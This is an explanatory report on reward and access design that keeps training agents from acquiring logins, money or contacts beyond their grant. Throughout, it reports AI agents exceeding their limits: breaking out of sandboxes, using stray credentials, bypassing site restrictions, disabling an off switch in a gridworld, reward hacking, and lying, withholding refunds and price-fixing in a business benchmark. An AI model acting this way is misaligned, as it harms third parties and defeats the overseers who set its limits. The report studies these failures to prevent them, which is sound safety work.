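The largest current case of restricted access, OpenAI's "offline world" for its most advanced models, is much less fine-grained. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI, 23 October 2026) explains that agents in reinforcement learning can search and browse web pages that OpenAI has indexed and stored, and can practise using web applications, but are not permitted to reach the live internet. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents to Use*, reports that agents can also communicate with one another inside it.

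OpenAI began restricting access after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which an account keeps even when no task needs them. The company had also designed its network controls so that compromising one service would not be enough to reach the internet. The work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

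These changes were not enough. According to OpenAI, a research agent assigned to find information about a person got past the network filter on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot questions. The company paused its most advanced training until 1 October. It now believes that "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the rule will stay until OpenAI has better safeguards.

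An agent can be cut off from the internet while the machines it runs on stay connected. A system with no connection to any outside network is called *air-gapped*. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that, after the July attack, experts suggested air-gapped testing may be essential for the models most capable of hacking. OpenAI says that disconnecting its research systems completely "isn't currently feasible", because its staff need outside connections to run and monitor experiments. These systems therefore keep some connection to the internet, and the agent's isolation depends on the software that blocks it from using that connection.

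OpenAI tested that software by having its strongest models attack it in an isolated copy of the research systems. The models were given source code and configuration details. In some tests they started with control of the host machine, so that OpenAI could check whether the outer layers would hold. The models found gaps, which OpenAI's staff worked to close. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about.

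The offline world keeps agents from acquiring real accounts, real money and outside help. But agents on different tasks can draw on the same large store of pages, whatever each task requires, so it is not strictly least privilege. Disconnection also does not limit excess access inside the environment. The agent that altered a post's time did so on a locally hosted site, and could have earned the same reward without an internet connection.

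On 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic's model Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites during tests and internal use. The suspension protects the owners of those websites but does not directly change what training rewards.

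### Permitted access and undiscovered gaps

An agent that needs access for one purpose can also use it for another, as OpenAI found with its package service. A designer who asks only whether a task needs a service will miss this kind of problem, so it helps to also ask what else the agent could do with the service and whether a read-only or private copy would be enough.

OpenAI gives a smaller example, in which an agent working for one of its employees noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began trying to log in to other machines without a good reason. It got into that employee's machines but not into other employees' machines. The restriction between employees worked as intended, but the agent had more access than it needed within the one employee's account, and it used that access.

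Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company searched records of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its standard sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find mistakes in how staff had configured the sandboxes. Models had used these mistakes but had not compromised any outside system.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that errors that allow unwanted access tend to go unnoticed, because people rarely attempt improper access in normal use. Reinforcement learning is much more likely to expose these errors, because agents try an enormous number of actions. If an agent found a gap once in 10,000 episodes, a run of a million episodes would contain about 100 such finds, even if training did nothing to make them more common.

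The group formula can make each find count heavily. If all the other attempts in a group of *G* score the same and one attempt scores higher, its advantage is

√(*G* − 1)

which rises from about 1.73 in a group of 4 to 3.87 in a group of 16, however small the improvement. A restriction that works 9,999 times in 10,000 therefore makes rewarded break-ins rare, but it does not make them unprofitable. Monitoring helps if it catches the break-in before the grader issues a reward. Anthropic, for instance, has built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action and ends the task.

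Too little access can make matters worse. A designer who cuts permissions without checking that the task can still be done may make it impossible, and so create the incentive to seek extra access that least privilege is meant to remove.

### Asking for more access

Narrow access also removes useful lessons from training. An agent that never sees another person's login gets no practice in leaving it alone. And if every task comes with exactly the right permissions, the agent never has to notice that it lacks one and ask for it. Employees do this all the time. An agent without the habit may give up when it lacks access in later work, or try to bypass the restriction.

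A designer can restore part of this with a *request channel*, a tool through which the agent asks for additional access during the task. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes an early version called a *prescript*, a rule that someone must follow before getting access. The rule creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". Progent has a similar approval step for deployed agents. Training involves too many episodes for people to answer every request, so the designer needs a simulated approver, which could be a simple program or a second language model with a written access policy.

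Access that the approver grants is no longer a side gain, because the agent has permission to hold it. But if the approver agrees to every request, training will favour asking for as much access as possible, and the agent will learn to gain influence through approved requests.

How strict the approver must be depends partly on what else it offers. Suppose, with invented figures, that read access to the venue's real calendar adds 8 points, an administrator's login adds 12, and each request costs 1 point in effort. The approver always grants read access, and it mistakenly grants the login in a share *a* of cases. An agent that asks only for read access gains 7 points. An agent that asks for the login first, and for read access if refused, gains on average

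−1 + 12*a* + 7(1 − *a*) = 6 + 5*a*

The greedy request raises the agent's expected reward only if the approver's error rate, *a*, is above 20%. If the approver had no read access to offer, asking for the login would raise it whenever 12*a* was greater than 1, so even an 8.4% error rate would be too high. Offering a modest permission that covers most of the need therefore lets the approver make more mistakes before the greedy request raises the expected reward.

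The tasks also need variety. In some, the agent should ask for access and the approver should agree. In others, the approver should refuse, and the grader has to judge the agent by the best result still possible without the access. An agent that turned down the chance to break in and made a sound, plain booking would get full marks. If the approver's refusal meant a score of 0, the designer would have built another impossible task. A third group should come with enough access from the start, so that the agent doesn't learn to ask out of habit.

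An approver that is itself a language model might be open to persuasion, and training would then reward the most persuasive requests. The designer can make this harder by giving the approver its own copy of the task and replacing the agent's free-form arguments with a short form that states the resource, the purpose and the time needed. The agent could still lie about the purpose, so the approver should compare the request with the task description and grant access that expires when the stated need has passed.

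## What happens when an agent is charged for what it acquires?

An agent that loses points for each acquisition learns to avoid those whose penalty exceeds the reward they bring, but it keeps making the others. A charge can therefore work if the designer can list the kinds of influence the agent could acquire, count each acquisition reliably, and set the penalty above its value to the task. Unlike least privilege, a charge leaves influence such as a login available to the agent, so training can discourage the agent from taking it.

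### Setting the price

In its simplest form, an *acquisition charge* changes the reward to

reward = task score − (price₁ × amount₁ + price₂ × amount₂ + ...)

with a term for each kind of influence on the designer's list, such as money, permissions and contacts. The amounts cover only what the agent obtains beyond its grant. In the venue task, the agent can spend its $5,000 budget without charge. If it talks a sponsor into giving it another $200, and the price is one point per $100, it loses 2 points.

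If the grader sees only the finished booking, the 3 points for initiative disappear, and the login's gain within the episode falls from 13 to 10.

| Price of the login | Score with the login | Score without it | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 | Taking it |
| 6 | 74 | 70 | Taking it |
| 12 | 68 | 70 | Leaving it |

A charge of 12 points is enough only because the grader cannot see the login. If the grader adds its 3 points again, the score with the login is 71, and training favours taking it. The same charge also fails in any task where the login is worth more. If a permission adds 30 points to another task, the agent still gains 18 points after the charge.

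A charge that is too low may not weaken the habit, because the group formula can reinforce a small lead as strongly as a large one. If the other three attempts all score 70, the attempt with the login gets the same advantage whether it scores 80 with no charge or 74 after a charge of 6. In that group, a charge below 10 has no effect, and a charge above 10 makes the advantage negative.

A very large penalty effectively bans an acquisition, but it can also obscure the other differences between attempts in a group. Suppose three attempts leave the login alone and score 70, 75 and 80, while a fourth earns 80 but loses 1,000 for taking the login. The penalty widens the spread of scores so much that the attempts at 70 and 80 get almost the same advantage, +0.57 and +0.59, even though one booking is mediocre and the other is good. If the fourth attempt had scored 75, their advantages would have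 been −1.41 and +1.41.

A larger penalty also doesn't reliably make up for acquisitions that the meter misses, even if it restores the average penalty. Suppose one attempt in a group takes the login and the others, which don't, all score alike. The attempt that takes the login gets an advantage of −1.73 if the meter detects it and +1.73 if not, however large the penalty. Training then discourages taking the login only if the meter detects it more than half the time. The size of the penalty does have some effect when scores also vary for other reasons.

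Permissions and contacts, unlike money, have no natural units. If every permission carries a flat charge of 12 points, an agent is charged 12 for an administrator's login but 36 for three narrow permissions to read the calendar, see prices and hold a room. An agent trained this way would learn to take the broadest permission it can find. So the designer has to base the charge for a permission on what it allows, and the charge for a contact on what that person can do for the agent.

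### A price that adjusts itself

A designer who does not know the right price can set a limit and let the training program find the price. This is a *constrained* form of reinforcement learning. The program looks for the policy with the best average task score among those that acquire no more than the limit on average. After each batch of episodes it updates the price:

new price = old price + step size × (average amount acquired − limit)

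and never lets it fall below zero. Suppose the limit is 0.05 logins per episode, the step size is 2, and the agent starts by taking the login in 80% of episodes. The price rises by 1.5 points per batch and passes 10 after seven batches. From then on the login no longer pays, and the agent takes it less and less. If it stops altogether, the price drifts down by 0.1 per batch until the login pays again. The price ends up hovering around 10, a figure that the designer never had to know.

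The step size must be chosen carefully, because if the price changes much faster than the policy can adapt, the two may keep reacting to each other without settling. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews rewards that change during training and lists the relation between their speed of change and the stability of learning as unresolved.

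A more serious weakness is that the limit applies to an average. Suppose the login is worth 30 points in one task out of 20 and 10 points in the rest, and the limit is 5%. With any charge between 10 and 30 points, the agent takes the login only in the 30-point tasks, which meets the limit exactly. It therefore learns to take access when access is worth most. A limit of zero removes this allowance, because the charge then rises with every acquisition and never falls, but this again amounts to a ban.

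### When a cap beats a price

A cap can also apply to each episode separately, so that the agent may acquire only a fixed amount in each one, however much it would gain from more. Economists have long compared caps with prices, because a government can either tax pollution or limit it. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) points out that a planner with complete knowledge can get the same result either way, since every price has an equivalent cap. The choice matters when the planner is unsure what compliance will cost.

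In Weitzman's model, somebody produces a good, such as clean air, which has benefits and costs. Here the good is restraint. Its benefit is the harm that the agent does not do, and its cost is the task score that the agent gives up. The advantage of a price over a cap is approximately

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

where σ² measures the designer's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit of restraint, and C″ is how steeply that cost rises from one unit to the next. B″ is a negative number for how steeply the benefit of a further unit falls. A price is better when Δ is positive, which happens when C″ is larger than B″ without its minus sign.

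As an invented example, suppose σ² is 4. If B″ is −1 and C″ is 3, the price is better by about 0.44. If B″ is −3 and C″ is 1, the cap is better by 4. The formula is generally lopsided against the price in this way, and Weitzman concludes that a price can be a disastrous choice far more often than a cap can.

A price works well for small sums of money. An agent with $60 it should not have can do roughly twice the harm of an agent with $30, so the benefit of restraint grows roughly in proportion to the sum. Credentials are different because a single one may let the agent create accounts for itself, and harm jumps at that point. Weitzman gives a comparable example, the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. He thinks it is not worthwhile to "fool around" with prices near such a threshold.

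He also warns against using prices when the cost of each further unit is nearly constant, since a tiny error in the price then leads to far too much or far too little output. The login is an extreme case, because the agent always gains by taking it at a price of 9 and never gains at 11.

When many producers have different and unrelated costs, a single price leads those with lower compliance costs to comply more. Similarly, across thousands of varied training tasks, deducting a fixed amount of reward for each contact would let the agent make an extra phone call where it helps a lot and skip it where it helps little. A cap of one call per task would apply regardless of how much an extra call would help.

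Weitzman's formula assumes smooth curves and producers who respond perfectly to a price, and neither assumption fits a half-trained policy choosing whether to open an old email. The formula still helps sort the list. A designer could put a modest price on extra contacts and small sums, and cap credentials at zero. Weitzman also notes that prices work badly when a pass-or-fail check is easy but exact measurement is hard. This supports capping credentials, because it is easier to see that an agent holds a new login than to measure how much access the login gives it.

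### The refund problem

If an agent is charged for its *net holdings*, giving a login back cancels the charge for acquiring it. The agent loses 12 points when it gains a login and gets 12 points back when it gives the login up. A designer might reasonably want an agent that gives a login back to score better than one that keeps it, and this is the natural way to arrange that.

| Step | Task score | Charge or refund |
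|---|---|---|
| Take the login | −2 | −12 |
| Make the better booking | +12 | 0 |
| Delete the login | 0 | +12 |
| **Total** | **+10** | **0** |

The agent finishes with 80 points, compared with 70 for the plain booking, just as it would if there were no charge. Raising the charge to 1,000 would not help, because the refund would rise with it.

The general result comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which studies *reward shaping*, or adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Shaping can go wrong, as in an example from Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper. An agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal earned extra reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

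Ng and colleagues' remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and to pay the agent for the change in potential at each step:

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount rate. Riding away from the goal now costs as much as riding towards it earned, and circling brings nothing. They proved that extra rewards of this form never change which policies are optimal.

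A charge on net holdings has this form. Let Φ be −12 times the number of extra logins the agent holds, and let γ be 1. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to s_T, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + ... + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the version with discounting, γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Only the start and the end count, so an agent that begins and ends with no extra logins is not penalized for those it held in between. This property makes shaping safe for speeding up learning but useless for changing what the agent learns to do.

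The theorem has one exception, at the end of the episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step removes the potential that the step before it added. Nothing follows the last step, so the final potential has to be zero for the guarantee to hold. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) shows that the best policy may change if an episode can end with some other potential. An agent that still holds the login at the end loses 12 points and scores 68. A net charge therefore teaches the agent to use access and then give it up, which guards against the carry-over route but leaves the use route open. The charge has this effect only if the program counts what the agent holds before the environment automatically takes anything back.

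The same gap exists for money. If the agent persuades a sponsor to give it $2,000 and spends it all on a grander room, its extra balance at the end is zero, so a net charge is also zero.

A designer can avoid the refund by charging for *gross acquisition*, meaning everything the agent takes, whatever happens to it later. The agent then loses 12 points for the login even if it deletes the login a minute later, and its score is 68. But this gives the agent no reason to return anything, and some reason to keep a login it might need again, because it would lose another 12 points for taking it a second time.

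Charging for each step an agent holds a resource encourages it to return the resource early. If a login is worth 10 points and the charge is 3 points per step, an agent that needs the login for four steps is charged 12 points and loses 2 by taking it. But an agent that can finish in two steps is charged 6 and gains 4, so the charge mostly teaches agents to work quickly. That is a poor lesson for credentials, because an agent can copy a calendar or create a second account in a single step. A gross charge large enough to remove the profit, plus a small holding charge, discourages taking the login and encourages returning it early.

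If the program gives refunds, it should also keep the charge for an item fixed within an episode. Otherwise, an agent that is charged 10 points for a login and refunded 12 would gain 2 points just by returning it.

### Pricing influence that nobody listed

A list of penalties covers only the gains its designer thought of. Few people listing the side gains in OpenAI's training environment would have included messages left on a software package service. Researchers have therefore looked for a general measure of influence, or of impact on the world, that a designer could use to penalize an agent without listing each gain.

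*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) suggested penalising *empowerment*, a measure of how much information an agent's possible actions could carry into the future state of the world. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment and gains more if it gets the key. Researchers usually reward empowerment instead, which can lead agents to pick up keys without any other incentive.

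Amodei and colleagues also explained why their suggestion would not quite work. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment, which can differ greatly from how much that control matters. A button that cuts the power to a million homes provides only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. Someone who writes down everything the agent does gives it as much empowerment as possible, even if the notes have little effect. The mismatch would be very large for a language agent. Approving a payment carries one bit, while typing 1,000 characters from a 64-character alphabet into a log that nobody reads carries up to 6,000. Penalizing empowerment could also reward destruction, since smashing a vase removes the option of smashing it later. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) repeats the warning.

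*Relative reachability* looks at which states the agent could still bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the penalty as

average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

where R(x; s) is how easily the agent can reach state s from x, and the baseline is a comparison state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the agent pays.

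This measure does not penalise an agent for acquiring influence such as a login, because the "max" sets the penalty to zero wherever reachability goes up, and a login makes more states reachable without making any unreachable. Replacing the "max" with the absolute difference penalises changes in both directions. Krakovna and colleagues compared the two forms in a small grid world where an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. They used the baseline in which the agent does nothing all episode. The agent disabled the switch when only losses were penalised, but left it alone when gains were penalised too. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a penalty on acquired influence. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising gains can get in the way of changes that people want.

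### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, penalises both gains and losses. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced it in small grid worlds. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random and have nothing to do with the task, and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them:

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × average over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

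R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it started with action a in state s. ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is close to penalizing power as defined in the power-seeking theorems.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a large grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, and small disturbances can spread. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The reward does not protect the green patterns already on the grid, and damage to them counted as a side effect. A single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network produced from random exploration, was enough to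 set the penalty. The comparison agent trained with PPO, a standard method, without the penalty.

| SafeLife task | Side effects, compared with PPO | Task reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove cells, easy | About three quarters | About the same |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with random new growth | 39% | 111% |

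These are good results for a method with no information about the value of the green cells. A cruder method, which penalizes any difference from the starting grid, did better on side effects in two of the tasks but usually earned no reward in the task with random growth. AUP is sensitive to λ, the weight on its penalty. When the experimenters raised λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving.

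SafeLife, however, measures damage and contains nothing like a login. AUP's formula suggests that it would penalize taking logins unevenly. Suppose an agent could collect 8 points for some auxiliary goal with an administrator's login and nothing without it, and the login sits in an old email. If the email will still be there a step later, an agent that does nothing now can take the login then. With a discount rate of 0.99, doing nothing is therefore worth 0.99 × 8, or 7.92, and taking the login at once changes the attainable score by only 0.08. If the email were about to vanish, doing nothing would be worth 0, and taking the login would change the score by 8. AUP would therefore penalize the agent a hundred times more for taking a login that is about to disappear than for taking one that will remain available, although the agent ends up with the same login. Most credentials left lying around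 an office remain available, so the smaller penalty would usually apply.

Because AUP uses the absolute value of the change in what the agent could attain, it would also penalize the agent for deleting the login if the agent could not get it back. An agent that took such a login would therefore have a reason to keep it.

### What the agent would have had anyway

Every impact measure compares the world with some baseline, and a poorly chosen baseline can teach an agent unwanted behaviour. The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid-world sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent penalised for departures from that state took the dish off the belt. An office agent with the same baseline would be penalised for any permission that an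 administrator gave it unasked, and might learn to turn such permissions down.

Using a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start removes that problem but creates another. In a second grid world, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to break.

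A *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and undoing the change doesn't cancel the penalty. For acquisitions, this baseline resembles a gross charge, while comparing with inaction since the start resembles a charge for holding time. Choosing between them involves the same trade-off over returning things. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. It should close the door behind itself, but a stepwise penalty gives it no credit for doing so. They regard the problem as unsolved.

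Stepwise comparison also misses delayed gains. If the agent asks a hotel manager for a favour that arrives two days later, the agent is not penalised for it, because the favour would have arrived whatever the agent did that day. Krakovna and colleagues correct for delays by simulating what would follow the action and what would follow inaction, which needs a reliable simulator. Doing nothing may also be harmful. Lindner and colleagues mention a car on a motorway, and a booking agent that goes silent mid-negotiation may lose the hotel room.

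### Helpers and language agents

An agent can avoid a penalty on its own holdings by getting someone else to hold the login. If a second agent looks up the real calendar and passes on the answer, the first makes the better booking without acquiring anything that the penalty covers. AUP can also fail to penalize this. If the helper answers questions about the venue and refuses everything else, the first agent's ability to pursue unrelated auxiliary goals hardly changes, so it receives almost no penalty for gaining a helper dedicated to its actual task.

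Adding up the holdings of an agent and every helper it starts would close the simplest version of this loophole. It would not cover agents that the first agent didn't start, such as those in parallel episodes at OpenAI that answered one another's notes. Only the agent that acquired the access would be charged, even if others used it, so training would discourage finding access and encourage accepting it from others. Charging for the *use* of access outside the grant, wherever it came from, penalizes the agent that benefits.

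The general measures are also hard to compute for a language agent. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not tractable beyond grid worlds with dozens of states. SafeLife has billions of states, and AUP worked there by using a learned estimate of one auxiliary value. For an agent with a browser and a mailbox, the state includes the contents of other people's computers and what those people think of the agent, so a useful estimate would have to cover both.

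Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid these estimates by having other language models score each proposed action. The penalty grows with the difference between those scores and the scores of a cautious default. An update rule like the one for the self-adjusting price sets the penalty's weight. In their test, an agent offered three solutions to each of 300 programming problems. Half the time, it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough solution. With a target of letting flawed code through 5% of the time, the system did so in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the most cautious solution solved 12.0%, and ignoring the penalty solved 29.0% but let flawed code through 55.0% of the time.

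So a penalty built from model judgments can keep a language agent's rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen level, but the agent finishes considerably less work. The system also only chose among a trained agent's answers and did not train the agent. Overman and Bayati note that controlling a long-run rate is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A designer could borrow their approach by having a model read the record of each episode and list what the agent obtained beyond what it was granted. However, an agent trained against such a judge might learn to hide its gains.

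### When the task is to make money

Charging an agent for the money it acquires makes no sense if its job is to make money. In Vending-Bench, a benchmark from the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and deals with customers. In the second version, the agent starts with $500 and is scored on its bank balance after a simulated year.

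Suppose a trainer used that balance as the reward and charged a share *p* of it:

reward = balance − *p* × balance = (1 − *p*) × balance

For any *p* below 1, the ranking of attempts stays the same, and the group formula gives each attempt the same advantage as before. Above 1, the agent gets a higher reward by losing money. Profit from sales therefore has to count as part of the grant, and the charge has to be based on how the agent acquired the rest.

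In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an average balance of about $8,000, the best result at that time. The model had also promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers, and in a version with competing machines it had organised price-fixing with its rivals. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the balance. This was an evaluation, but a trainer who used the same score as a reward would reinforce keeping a dollar owed to a customer as much as earning one.

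A designer can set a precise charge for some of this conduct. If the agent owes a customer $3 and keeps it, deducting $3 from the score only makes it indifferent between paying and not paying, so the charge has to exceed $3. The right charge for price-fixing is harder to set, because nobody knows how much of the year's profit came from the agreement. An agent that earns an extra $1,000 from a cartel still gains $800 after a $200 charge. Weitzman prefers a cap when the gain is uncertain and the line between allowed and forbidden is sharp. Both conditions hold here, so it is safer to end the episode with a failing score when the agent makes such a deal.

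### Prices that real work does not have

Deducting reward for what an agent acquires makes training less like the work it prepares for, since an employee who meets a useful contact at a hotel does not lose salary for it. The agent may also learn the size of each penalty along with the task. If its instructions list the penalties, it can work out when a login is worth the deduction, which is a poor way to decide whether to use someone else's password.

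Charges also discourage good work whenever the meter counts too much. Suppose each new contact loses the agent 1 point, and calling a third hotel would improve the booking by 0.8 points on average. The agent learns to stop at two, though most employers would want it to make the third call. The SafeLife agent that stopped moving is the extreme case. Lindner and colleagues expect this pressure towards inaction to be strongest where ordinary actions have many unpredictable effects. Sending an email to a busy office is one such action.

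The designer can limit the damage by writing a generous grant. Ordinary purchases within the budget, calls to listed venues and any access that an approver has agreed to should be exempt from the charge. The charge then applies only to what the agent took without permission, where wrongly discouraging an acquisition does the least harm. But to write a grant this detailed, the designer has to work out in advance what each task may need, which least privilege also requires.

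## Does scoring results per unit of resources used discourage acquisition?

Scoring results per unit of resources used discourages acquisition only if the score counts nearly every resource that contributed to the result. A *normalised score* is a task result divided by, or otherwise adjusted for, the resources used to reach it. An agent trained on such a score learns to avoid waste, including acquisitions that use up more than they bring in. But if the agent can get resources that the score doesn't count, such as computing time on somebody else's account, normalising can make them more attractive than they would be under an unadjusted score. Several teams have trained language-model agents with rewards that penalised resource use, and most of the agents came to use fewer resources. None of these experiments measured whether the agents acquired less influence.

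### Ratio, difference and budget

A designer can adjust a score for resources in three ways:

ratio: reward = result ÷ resources used

difference: reward = result − price × resources used

fixed budget: reward = result, and the episode stops when the budget runs out

A fixed budget resembles the spending cap in a narrow sandbox, extended to things like computing time and tool calls.

All three measure use, so an unused login doesn't lower a normalised score, whereas an acquisition charge applies from the moment the agent takes the login. Suppose an agent finds ten logins in emails it had to read anyway and saves them all. Apart from any small effect from the effort of saving them, its score is the same as if it had saved none. If the logins still work in the next episode, the carry-over route is also open.

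### What the meter misses

Suppose each budget unit in the venue task covers a fixed amount of searching, messaging and computing. Without the administrator's login, the agent scores 70 and uses 10 units. If it uses the login and the grader cannot see this, it scores 80. That attempt takes 13 units, but 5 of them run on the administrator's account, so the meter records only 8.

| Attempt | Score | Units counted | Score per unit | Score minus 1 point per unit |
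|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain booking | 70 | 10 | 7.0 | 60 |
| Login, agent's own units counted | 80 | 8 | 10.0 | 72 |
| Login, all units counted | 80 | 13 | 6.2 | 67 |
| Hardly trying | 30 | 2 | 15.0 | 28 |

The login raises the score by 14% without normalisation and by 43% when results are divided by metered units. If the meter counts all 13 units, the ratio drops to 6.2, which is lower than without the login. The two ratios are equal when the meter counts 80 ÷ 7, or about 11.4, units, so it has to count at least 3.5 of the 5 hidden units to remove the login's advantage.

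A ratio can even create an incentive to acquire where there was none. Suppose the login doesn't improve the booking, and the agent loses the 2 points of effort. Its raw score is 68, so training on the raw score favours leaving the login alone. But 68 points on 8 metered units is 8.5 per unit, which is higher than the 7.0 it gets without the login.

Subtracting a penalty for each metered unit has the same weakness, and a larger penalty makes it worse. A penalty of 1 point per unit widens the login's lead from 10 points to 12, and a penalty of 4 points widens it to 18. If the meter counts everything, a larger penalty helps. The login still leads by 7 points when the penalty is 1 point per unit, but at 4 points per unit it scores 28 and the plain booking scores 30.

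With a fixed budget of 10 units, the agent that takes the login has 2 units left to improve its booking, and it can keep using the administrator's account. Such outside help is more valuable when the budget is tighter. It can also come from agents in other episodes. On OpenAI's message board, for example, an agent could use a result that other agents had spent their own budgets to find.

Even ordinary costs are easy to miss. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares runs with similar amounts of text in the model's context and finds that those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much, because the model rereads its context after each call. A designer who measured only context size would hardly see the difference. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), a program divides tasks among agents of different sizes according to the value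 and cost of their plans. When the experimenters added a cost for the delay of each tool call, the largest agent's share fell from 23% to 11%. Its plans used the most tools, and tool calls had previously added nothing to a plan's cost.

The meter in Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, is fairly typical. Their agent either answers a question itself or passes it to one of several outside models, and earns

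reward = success × (K − λ × cost)

where success is 0 or 1, K is a fixed bonus and λ sets the weight of the cost. The cost adds up the price of every call to an outside model, plus fixed overheads. It has no entry for work on an account that the agent was not supposed to have, or for help like that of the outside chatbot that an OpenAI agent reached in September.

Complete metering is realistic in a closed environment, where the designer runs every service and can count all the work an episode triggers toward its resource use, no matter who owns the account that does the work. On the live internet, the designer cannot see most of that work. Some help, such as half an hour of a hotel manager's time, also has no obvious unit.

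The agent must also be unable to alter the measurement of its resource use. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task's set-up. In one METR task, the model has to make a script run faster, so the score depends directly on a measured resource. According to a BlueDot post about trying to reproduce the findings, METR reported very high rates of cheating on that task.

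### A ratio can favour doing very little

An agent that sends one hasty message and books whatever comes back might score 30 points using 2 units. That is 15.0 points per unit, the highest ratio in the table, but subtracting 1 point per unit used would give it 28, the lowest score by far.

A ratio measures the average return on all the units, but an employer deciding whether to use more cares about the return on the next unit. If 10 units have been used and 2 more units of plain work raise the score from 70 to 75, the ratio falls from 7.0 to 6.25, but the score minus the units used rises from 60 to 63.

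Training a model to use fewer resources can raise its results per unit of resources while making the results themselves worse. *OTC* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports an example, using a measure called *tool productivity*, which is correct answers divided by tool calls. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a small mathematics model to make fewer calls and tried it on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition. It solved 20.0% of the problems with an average of 0.6 calls per problem, while the comparison model solved 26.7% with an average of 2.0. Its tool productivity was 33.3, compared with 13.4 for the other model.

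Subtracting a penalty for each unit of resources used can also favor hardly trying if the penalty is too high. In the venue task, hardly trying scores higher than the plain booking at any penalty above 5 points per unit. If all resources are counted, using the login stops raising the reward at a penalty of about 3.3 points. A designer who counts everything can therefore avoid both problems with a penalty between about 3.3 and 5 points, but would have to know these figures to choose it.

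Another remedy is to stop rewarding further savings below a certain cost. *COLLATOR* (2026) trains a model that assigns work to other models and gives it a bonus for low cost. The bonus stops growing once the cost falls to a limit fixed in advance for each task. If the designer of the venue task set the limit at 10 units, the plain booking and the booking with the login would earn the same bonus. The hidden units would then add nothing to the login's advantage, although the better booking would still be worth 10 points.

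### Training agents to make fewer calls

Wang and colleagues did not use tool productivity itself as the reward. They multiplied the score for a correct answer by a factor that falls as the number of calls departs from a benchmark. In one version, the benchmark *n* is the fewest calls that any successful attempt at the question has needed. If *n* is at least 1, a correct answer after *m* calls earns

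reward = sin(π × m ÷ (m + n))

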